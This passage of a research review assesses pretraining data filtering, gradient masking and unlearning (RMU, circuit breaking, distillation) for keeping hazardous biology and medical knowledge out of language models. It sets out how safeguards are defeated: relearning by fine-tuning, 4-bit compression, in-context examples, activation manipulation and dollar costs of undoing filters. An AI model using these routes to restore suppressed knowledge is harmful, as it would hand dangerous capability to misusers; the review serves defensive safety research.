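Many older scientific papers exist only as scans, which software converts to text using optical character recognition (OCR). The software makes mistakes, and a blocklist that looks for exact terms will miss "flour" misread as "f1our" or a word split across two lines. A classifier may tolerate a few such errors. There seem to be no published tests of hazard filters on scanned papers or on text in languages other than English.

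The closest evidence concerns toxicity. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) applied an existing toxicity classifier, made for modern web text, to old public-domain books and newspapers. It generalised very poorly: it tended to give higher scores to texts with many capital letters and seemed overly sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". The group then trained its own classifier, Celadon, on mostly scanned texts in nine languages, labelled by a language model.

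The classifier Celadon had F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.99 for different kinds of toxicity, but Arnett and colleagues call such figures misleading. Most texts are harmless, so a classifier can score well by labelling nearly everything harmless. Celadon's accuracy was between 70 and 75 per cent on a measure that accounts for this imbalance. Hazardous technical text is probably much rarer than toxic text in old newspapers, which would make the problem worse.

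A developer could identify badly scanned documents. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on a large collection of openly usable text, describes a tool that estimates OCR quality in at least 80 languages, although the tool is less accurate for documents with few errors. The developer could send documents with poor scores to a classifier even if they contain no blocklist terms.

Tests on code and tables are missing too. O'Brien and colleagues' training data included posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites used by programmers and scientists. Most of the deleted StackExchange documents they inspected looked like false alarms. Filters may make the opposite error with tables, which can consist almost entirely of numbers, with the subject named once in a caption. If the software that extracts text from a web page drops the caption, there is little left for a keyword list or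 classifier to detect.

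## Pretraining experiments on filtered corpora

The hazardous documents that a filter misses are too rare to count directly, so researchers train one model on a filtered corpus and another on the original, then compare the two models' knowledge. The comparison also shows how much useful knowledge the filter removed. It requires a good test of knowledge, and researchers had to correct a weakness in the WMDP benchmark before using it.

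### Right answers without the question

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25 per cent. They also found that three open models, shown only the four possible answers and not the question, picked the right one 50 to 55 per cent of the time. A model can still use these shortcuts after biology is filtered out of its training data, so its score understates the filter's effect.

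The group therefore made two harder versions of the test. The robust version drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question text, which leaves 868. The other version drops the answer choices from the prompt. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as the model's answer. The model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out 197 that depended on the list of options, such as those with "all of the above".

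Some shortcuts remain in the robust version. The published totals imply that the three models would get 27 to 34 per cent of its questions right without reading them. But some of the 405 discarded questions probably tested knowledge. The stricter of the group's two main filters lowered the score on them from 73 to 49 per cent, which is hard to explain if they required only exam technique. An option that states a true fact about viruses may stand out to a model that knows some virology, whatever the question was.

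### Biology in a model with 6.9 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and exam-style text. They stopped there because the unfiltered model could by then answer half of the original WMDP biology questions. They used some documents twice when training the filtered models, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

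The strong filter used the blocklist alone in both stages. The weak filter added the classifier only in the final stage. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust version | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, no answer choices | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

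Without answer choices, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. When given the choices, both filtered models still scored about 10 points above chance. The remaining shortcuts may explain some of that margin, and a model can also use ordinary biology to rule out implausible options. The 1.4-point gap between the two filters is within the sampling error of a test with 868 questions, so they are hard to tell apart.

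A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed multiple-choice practice questions along with the biology. To check this, the group trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions that the blocklist had not flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust version and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model seems to lack the knowledge.

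Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and hardly at all with the weak one. The group also tried the other two combinations of filters, and the two models whose final stage used the blocklist alone had the lowest MMLU scores, both about 43.2 per cent. Deleting too much from the last, science-rich stage may therefore cause the drop, although each combination was trained only once. The weak filter's higher average is probably not a real benefit, because it comes almost entirely from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the extra exam practice alone moved scores on that test by 8 to 10 points.

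General tests are a poor measure of what specialists would lose from filtering. The group tested harmless biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics, the subjects a vaccine researcher would care about most, because they overlap so much with WMDP.

The unfiltered model had also learned fairly little specialist biology. It scored 43 per cent on the robust questions, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored about 65 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a crude filter can keep a small amount of specialist biology out of a model of modest ability, but weaker evidence about models that learn much more from the same pages.

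O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous WMDP papers with wrong facts, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests the false papers tended to raise scores. They suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

### What "33 per cent" means in Anthropic's experiment

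Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models at a size they call medium. To keep the amount of data equal, they drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool. With the best filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4 to 30.8 ± 0.4 per cent.

The group describes this as a 33 per cent reduction relative to the random baseline. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that and the filtered model 5.8 points above it, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points, or one third. Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right. But a reader who sees only "33 per cent" could easily overestimate the change, which was about three questions in every hundred.

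The percentage is also imprecise because the starting lead was so small. If the margins are standard errors, the reduction is 33 per cent, give or take about 6. The group tried a range of thresholds and highlighted this one, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. At this threshold, they found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, the general exam or its chemistry and biology questions.

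By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42 per cent of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing on the robust questions, and all of it on the questions without answer choices. The studies used different questions, models and filters, so this doesn't show that the blocklist was better than Anthropic's classifier. Chen and colleagues did not correct for shortcuts. But both their models scored well below the 46 per cent that always choosing the longest answer gets on the biology questions, so they apparently hadn't learned this shortcut or much biology.

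### Hiding words instead of deleting pages

Rathi and Radford tested filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the forget domain. They used educational web pages because even their largest models learned too little medicine from ordinary web pages.

The experiments compared deleting whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. In a sentence about salmonella on lettuce, the model isn't trained to predict "salmonella", but it can use the word to predict what follows, and might still learn something about the word by doing so. Token removal also ignores those predictions, but replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the word and has to read sentences with gaps.

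Token filtering helps because medical text is scattered across many documents. Rathi and Radford's classifier identified only about 23 per cent of documents as free of medical tokens. Their document filter removed 18 per cent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did across a range of thresholds.

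The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On health questions that people often search for, an AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with token removal recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight. The model trained with document filtering still listed chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery.

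### Compute slowdown and scale

To compare filters across model sizes, Rathi and Radford take a filtered model's loss on medical text and work out how much training compute an unfiltered model would need for the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that amount. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the token-removal model's loss on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

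The 7,000 figure seems to involve some extrapolation. Each model was trained on an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. The largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series. The slowdown is clearly very large, but the exact figure depends on the trend continuing below the smallest model.

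Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, because Rathi and Radford found that loss on medical text fell more slowly with training compute for filtered models than for unfiltered ones. Suppose this loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for unfiltered models and C^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is training compute and β is smaller than α. A filtered model with compute C then matches an unfiltered one with compute proportional to C^(β/α), so the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1−β/α). If β were half of α, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown 10 times larger.

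A likely explanation is that a larger training run gives an unfiltered model more medical text, whereas a filtered model has to learn medicine from related subjects and whatever the filter missed. In the same example, though, the filtered model with 100 times as much compute would match an unfiltered model that had 10 times as much compute as before. Filtering slows learning without capping it, so a large enough filtered model could still reach a level of knowledge that worries its developer.

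Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 per cent of the way through training, so a developer can't make up for an unfiltered start by cleaning only the later data.

### The cost of labelling errors

These results depend on a good classifier, so Rathi and Radford tested what happens with a worse one. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. They randomly flipped some of its labels between medical and non-medical, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting corpora. Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate to about 19 per cent, rather than 21, because some flips correct existing mistakes.

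At low error rates, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while at high rates further errors made little difference. This would be expected if a model learns more from its first medical examples than from later ones. Improving a classifier from good to excellent could therefore help more than improving it from poor to mediocre.

A real filter's errors are less evenly spread than random flips, so they can leave complete explanations in the corpus instead of isolated words. The experiment shows that small error rates matter, but the size of the effect could be quite different for a real filter.

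Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier by filtering aggressively, with a very low threshold for removing data. They argue that a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In their experiments, stricter thresholds gave a better balance between losing medical knowledge and retaining other knowledge as models grew. But at a given model size, stricter filtering also worsened performance on everything else, and a developer would need more compute to make up for it.

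Using a better classifier is less wasteful. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove exactly 20 per cent of tokens, the more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels made only slightly worse filters, but the gap grew with model size.

### Confining what the model learns from missed text

Another response to labelling errors is to train on the unwanted text but keep what the model learns from it in parameters that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method of this kind called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It works as follows:

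1. The developer reserves a small share of the parameters in each layer for the forget domain, about 3 per cent of the main components in one experiment.
2. On text labelled as forget domain, the model uses all its parameters to make predictions, but training changes only the reserved ones.
3. On a sample of text that is confidently labelled harmless, the training procedure switches the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them.
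4. On all other text, including any unwanted documents that the classifier missed, training proceeds normally.
5. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method's tolerance for errors depends on the fourth step. Once the reserved parameters have begun to handle the forget domain, a missed document on the same subject should mostly change those parameters, even though nothing restricts its updates to them. Shilov and colleagues measured the updates that unlabelled text would cause and found that text from the forget domain produced larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than in the others.

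The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain and some of the Spanish deliberately left unlabelled. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, and a model with 64 million parameters trained on it normally. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the model. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all of the missed text, and even a few missed stories made filtering considerably less effective.

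Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. For the largest model, it stayed at or below 2 per cent even when the labels missed 40 per cent of the Spanish. SGTM also slowed the learning of English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the final SGTM model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was four-fifths of the way through training.

Spanish is a favourable case because it has its own vocabulary and the unlabelled stories were a random sample of the same collection. The documents a real classifier misses tend to differ from those it catches, so the model might not process them as part of the same domain, and training on them would then change the ordinary parameters.

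In a second, more realistic test, the group trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and each article got only one label, so articles on medicine or chemistry could contain unlabelled biology. For comparison, a weak filter deleted the biology articles, and a strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

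The table shows what percentage less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each method's loss. A figure of 95 means it would need one twentieth of the compute, and 99 means one hundredth.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring sciences. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology by this measure, with little damage to the neighbouring sciences. The filters have negative figures for other subjects because they replaced the deleted articles with more text on those subjects, while SGTM used part of its training on biology that it later discarded. Whether SGTM is worth the extra compute depends on how much the last few per cent of biology matters. The group could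 measure removal only by loss, because models of this size are too weak for a test like WMDP.

SGTM also produces both versions needed for a split release, one from before the deletion for vetted users and one from after it for the public. With the standard settings, however, the version for vetted users was 85 per cent behind in biology on the same measure. Looser settings reduced that gap to 30 per cent, but the deletion then removed less biology (88 per cent instead of 99).

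Later work extends this approach. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models with a shared core and several removable modules for different domains. During training, text from one of these domains also updates the core with a set probability, and a lower probability isolates the domain more strongly. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies related methods to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its outputs) and 32 billion in fine-tuning. Earlier experiments used models with at most 5 billion parameters. But the newer experiments attach the removable parts to a model that has already finished pretraining, so they do not test keeping knowledge out of a large model from the start.

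### Larger models and the few documents that remain

Rathi and Radford are optimistic about imperfect labels because filtering worked better as their models grew, but Shilov and colleagues expect that filtering data for larger models will require more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant malicious text in a training corpus. In that research, the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. A filter that misses a fixed share of documents leaves ten times as many in a corpus ten times the size, so a larger training run is more likely to include enough of them to influence the model.

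Rathi and Radford themselves raise a similar concern, that filtering could become less effective again beyond some model size because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Their optimism and this warning can both be right, because the slowdown is calculated from average loss over a large body of medical text. Learning one rare but important fact from one missed page would barely change that average. The poisoning comparison is also imperfect, because attackers design their text to have an effect and repeat it, whereas a stray technical page may have little effect and appear only once.

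The case for aggressive filtering also assumes that large models can learn harmless subjects efficiently from less text. The same efficiency would help them learn hazardous subjects from whatever hazardous text remains. Aggressive filtering therefore works only if it removes a much larger share of the hazardous text than of the harmless text, enough to outweigh this efficiency.

Research on ordinary quality filters shows how much large models can learn from poor material. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. For small models, some of the filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the data, the unfiltered sample gave the best results. They also added documents with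 the words in random order, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of this scrambled text than without it. They suggest that seeing "France" and "Paris" close together is useful even when the sentence makes no sense.

A scrambled pancake recipe would likewise teach a model that flour, milk and half an hour go together, but not that the batter should rest for half an hour. The finding makes it more plausible that large models learn associations from fragments, but it does not show that they can recover a procedure. It also suggests that aggressive filtering deprives larger models of more knowledge, because they could have learned something from the harmless pages that the filter deletes. If developers respond by loosening their quality filters, their hazard filters will have to screen many more badly written pages.

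### Why filtering toxic text can backfire

Filtering has worked less well for toxic language than for technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies in which researchers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. Both groups suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

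O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of these studies. They found the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable than the other to prompts containing examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. In contrast, the models they had trained on data filtered for biology withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

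They propose that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. A specialist fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so deleting those documents can keep a model from learning it. Rudeness and willingness to help with a harmful request require no rare information. A model can build an insult from words it learned in harmless contexts, and a few examples in a prompt are enough to show it the style.

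This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in more than the kind of text removed. The models trained on data filtered for toxicity were smaller than the biology models, had been through safety training and were tested for compliance. The biology models had no safety training and were tested for knowledge. Comparing the two kinds of filtering in otherwise identical models would be more convincing.

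Rathi and Radford tested whether removing knowledge also makes refusals harder to teach. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal learned this best, refusing health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. So the filtering method may affect later safety training as much as the choice of what to remove.

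Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model can distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. It can't identify toxic text this way, since most words in toxic text also occur in harmless text. Small models trained with token filtering could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer that removed both subjects would probably struggle to train the model to refuse questions about one and attempt questions about the other.

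## Relearning experiments and the comparison with unlearning

Test scores after pretraining describe a model as released. For an open-weight model, the developer also needs to know how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing knowledge. Researchers measure this by fine-tuning the model, usually on the kind of text the filter removed. They also use these relearning tests to compare filtering with unlearning, which takes much less compute because it starts from a finished model.

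### How unlearning changes a model

Unlearning methods usually need a forget set, which is a sample of text from the forget domain, and a retain set, which is a sample from the retain domain. The simplest method trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Other methods interfere with the model's internal processing.

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as lists of numbers called activations, which the later layers build on. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, scrambles the activations for hazardous text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe its objective as the sum of two terms, which amounts to minimising

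L = |h(x_f) − u|² + |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²

Here x_f is a text from the forget set, x_r is a text from the retain set, h gives the activations of the model during unlearning, h₀ gives those of the original model, and u is a random vector. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards u, which carries no useful information for the later layers. The second term keeps the activations for other text as they were.

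Circuit breaking is similar but has no random target. It adds small trainable components at several layers and trains them until the activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. This is meant to erase any information that later layers could extract linearly. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to draw out unwanted answers and then trains the model not to give them.

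### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

After unlearning, a model can score as badly on WMDP as one trained on filtered data, but the two behave differently when someone trains them again.

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters. In the same year, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on text from the same domain as the test but independent of the facts tested. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a recovery rate of over 88 per cent in their experiments.

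Unlearned knowledge sometimes returns without any further training. People often compress open models to 4 bits per parameter so that they fit on smaller computers, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression. This is probably because unlearning changes most parameters only slightly, and rounding each one to one of 16 possible values cancels the change.

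Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second one on English alone to stand in for perfect filtering. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost the same. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random parameters and learned to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. They got the same result with multiplication and division as the forget domain and addition and subtraction as the retain domain.

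Two models can give nearly identical answers while one still has most of a language stored in its parameters. This makes it hard to certify an unlearned model by asking it questions.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) offer an explanation in *RepSelect* of why the knowledge survives. They studied the directions in which a model's activations vary most when it reads hazardous biology. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36 per cent of the variation on harmless text. These directions correspond to very common words and broad terms such as "virus", while weaker ones respond to specialised content. Of the changes that the older unlearning methods made along the strongest directions analysed, 33 to 41 per cent were in the top 50. The figure for a short fine-tuning run was 34 per cent.

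On this account, unlearning mostly damages general machinery that the model needs to read about any biology, and fine-tuning repairs it. Neither changes the specialist facts much. This would also explain why unlearning tends to harm neighbouring subjects. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a related point, that unlearned models suppress the target knowledge instead of erasing it.

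### Stronger unlearning methods since 2025

Sondej and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a more selective method. Before each update, it shrinks the part that lies along the most prominent directions. The method considers 512 directions and multiplies the part of the update along each one by λ_min/λ, where λ measures that direction's prominence and λ_min is the lowest value among the 512. A direction ten times as prominent as the least prominent one therefore keeps a tenth of its update, and most of the change goes into directions specific to the forget set. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

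The tests covered three models and five forget sets, two of which covered hazardous biology and computer security. After fine-tuning, the method had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods. The ratios are this large partly because the older methods achieved little under the comparison's rules, which stopped unlearning once it had slightly altered the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. But the absolute results are also good. For Llama 3.1 on WMDP biology, the average probability of each token in the correct answer was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 after fine-tuning. An attacker who knew how the method worked did no better. Accuracy on the general exam MMLU stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original model's.

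This is evidence against the view that unlearning after pretraining can never be robust. However, the fine-tuning used only 282 texts on WMDP biology, repeated ten times. The test questions came from a separate set, so the model couldn't learn the answers from the fine-tuning text. That makes the experiment a sensible check for hidden knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a large collection of papers that includes the answers. Sondej and colleagues also did not compare their method with filtering.

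Other recent tests have involved even less retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a method that kept a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology at 26 per cent, about the level of guessing, after three passes through a relearning set. In a test with 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 36 per cent. This was lower than with the standard method in the comparison, but still 11 points above chance after very few examples.

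Another approach prepares the model for small changes to its parameters. Instead of minimising the unlearning loss L at the current parameters θ, it minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ]

The disturbance δ represents how an attacker's fine-tuning might change the parameters, but an attacker can keep fine-tuning until they have moved further than ρ. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Korean and arithmetic, a method of this type lost much of its effect as the fine-tuning got longer.

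Lee and colleagues' own solution follows from their experiment with the third model. If a fresh model trained to imitate one without the unwanted knowledge also lacks it, a developer can first suppress the knowledge with ordinary unlearning and then train a new model on the suppressed model's outputs. Developers already use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model learns the behaviour shown in the outputs but not the knowledge still hidden in the suppressed model. In some of the group's tests, it resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

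Starting from random parameters is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. The parameters of the damaged model are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α controls how much of the old model survives. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts afresh. More damage gave more resistance and took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining would take. This comes on top of the cost of the original model, so it saves money only for a developer who has already trained one without a filter.

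Distillation also makes it easier to deal with hazardous text that is hard to find. The developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Nobody has to find every Korean page, because the suppressed model gives useless predictions on all of them and the new model learns nothing from those predictions. In principle, the same would hold for paraphrases and scattered fragments of a hazardous text, provided the suppression extends to them. If unlearning on English papers left the suppressed model able to predict the French versions well, the new model would learn from those predictions.

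The evidence on realistic knowledge is weaker. When the target was WMDP and the model had about 2 billion parameters, the damage-and-repair method consistently improved resistance to relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training corpus.

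### Filtered models against unlearned ones

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they chose because earlier tests had found it the most resistant to tampering of the available methods. Without tampering, the two were about equally effective. Circuit breaking suppressed WMDP scores slightly more when the questions included answer choices, and filtering suppressed them slightly more when they didn't.

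The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the hazardous WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The earlier studies they knew of had stopped at 3,000 steps or fewer. They found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant as those with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models' scores rose but ended well below the unfiltered model's.

This was a demanding test because the fine-tuning papers included some that the benchmark's makers had used to write the questions, so even a model with no prior knowledge of the subject could learn answers from them. A rise in the score therefore doesn't show that the filter had left knowledge in the model. The test measures how fast a model learns as well as how much knowledge it started with.

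The difference between filtering and circuit breaking is clearer when the fine-tuning text is harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with Wikipedia text in place of the hazardous papers, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. For an open-weight release, this may matter as much as the deliberate attack, because companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents and could accidentally restore hazardous knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed.

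Filtering did not always resist attacks better than circuit breaking. Putting 16 questions and their answers in the prompt raised the filtered models' scores more than the circuit-broken models' scores. Directly manipulating activations also worked surprisingly well against filtering when the model could see the answer choices, but it failed when the choices were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Models with both safeguards resisted the attacks best overall.

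Rathi and Radford found a much smaller gap between unlearning and ordinary document filtering. They fine-tuned their medical models on research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and counted the tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal, which replaces medical words with blanks, took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing loss masking took only three times as many, and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as many. Their headline claim that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning therefore depends on token removal, whereas most developers who filter remove whole documents.

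Counting tokens until full recovery probably understates the advantage of filtering. RMU models started with a much higher loss on medical text, but it dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker who would settle for most of the lost ability could stop much earlier with an RMU model. Filtering's advantage also grew with model size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, and this proportion shrank faster for RMU than for any kind of filtering.

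The selective masking method SGTM confines unwanted knowledge to parameters that the developer later deletes. In the main test by Shilov and colleagues, restoring that knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps after SGTM as after their strict filter.

These results favour filtering over the unlearning methods that the two groups tested. Neither group tested newer methods like RepSelect, so it would be useful to compare a filtered model directly with one treated with such a method, on a large collection of papers.

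### What it costs to undo a filter

Filtering can be ten times more resistant than unlearning and still be cheap to defeat. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. Several members of the 2026 team work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in the original study.

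O'Brien and colleagues reported that the fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for four runs, which gives 8.5 processor-hours for each. They round this up to 10 and multiply by a rental price of $5 an hour to get $50 per run. Their reading seems right, because at the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved in pretraining, a model of this size would take about 8.7 processor-hours to train on 305 million tokens.

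The word "reversing" is harder to justify, because the $50 pays for only a partial recovery and nobody has measured the cost of a full one. Maiwald and colleagues write that it takes up to 305 million tokens to recover the lost performance, but the experiment stopped at that point. O'Brien and colleagues counted filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's WMDP score stayed below the unfiltered model's, and it stayed well below.

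Still, the cost of the attack is unlikely to stop anyone determined. Ten times as much fine-tuning would cost about $500. Fine-tuning a model with a hundred times as many parameters on the original number of tokens would cost roughly $5,000, if the hardware ran equally efficiently. Pretraining one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took 15,632 processor-hours, which would cost about $78,000 at the same hourly price, more than a thousand times the cost of the whole attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

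O'Brien and colleagues reply that computation may not be the bottleneck, because the attacker also needs good text to train on. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. Truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble than a fairly harmless proxy.

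The $200,000 is a poor guide to this cost because it covers the tests as well as the papers. Experts wrote or checked thousands of questions for WMDP, and an attacker could do without those questions. The papers came from PubMed, and most of the work of collecting them is in choosing which to include. More generally, most of the text that a filter removes from web training data is still on the web for someone else to collect.

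The argument is stronger for material that is scarce or hard to recognise. A novice, the sort of person a filter is supposed to hinder, may not know which of several thousand papers matter. Collecting the text and fine-tuning on it also take some technical skill. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people may lack either the data or the ability to fine-tune a model. But AI systems can now do much of the programming, so lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier. With an open-weight model, only one person has to do the work and upload the result for others.

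O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to what a model gains from it. The data bottleneck is therefore a reasonable hope with little evidence to support it.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A model trained on perfectly filtered data doesn't know the removed subject, but it can still learn it. To improve on filtering, a developer has to make the model unusually bad at learning the subject. Glarou and Jaggi tried this with a method called DETER. They filtered medical documents out of a web corpus, as described earlier, but set aside some of the most medical ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used these documents for one step that adjusted the model's parameters to make the text less probable. This is gradient ascent, one of the crudest unlearning techniques, which tends to damage everything else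 a model knows when used on a finished model.

It did much less harm when it was spread through pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model had to train on to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size on other PubMed text.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
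| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the model 20 times as resistant to relearning as document filtering alone did. Its loss on general web text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The loss rose more on biology, as it does with every method here. On the correct answers to biology exam questions, the increase was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering.

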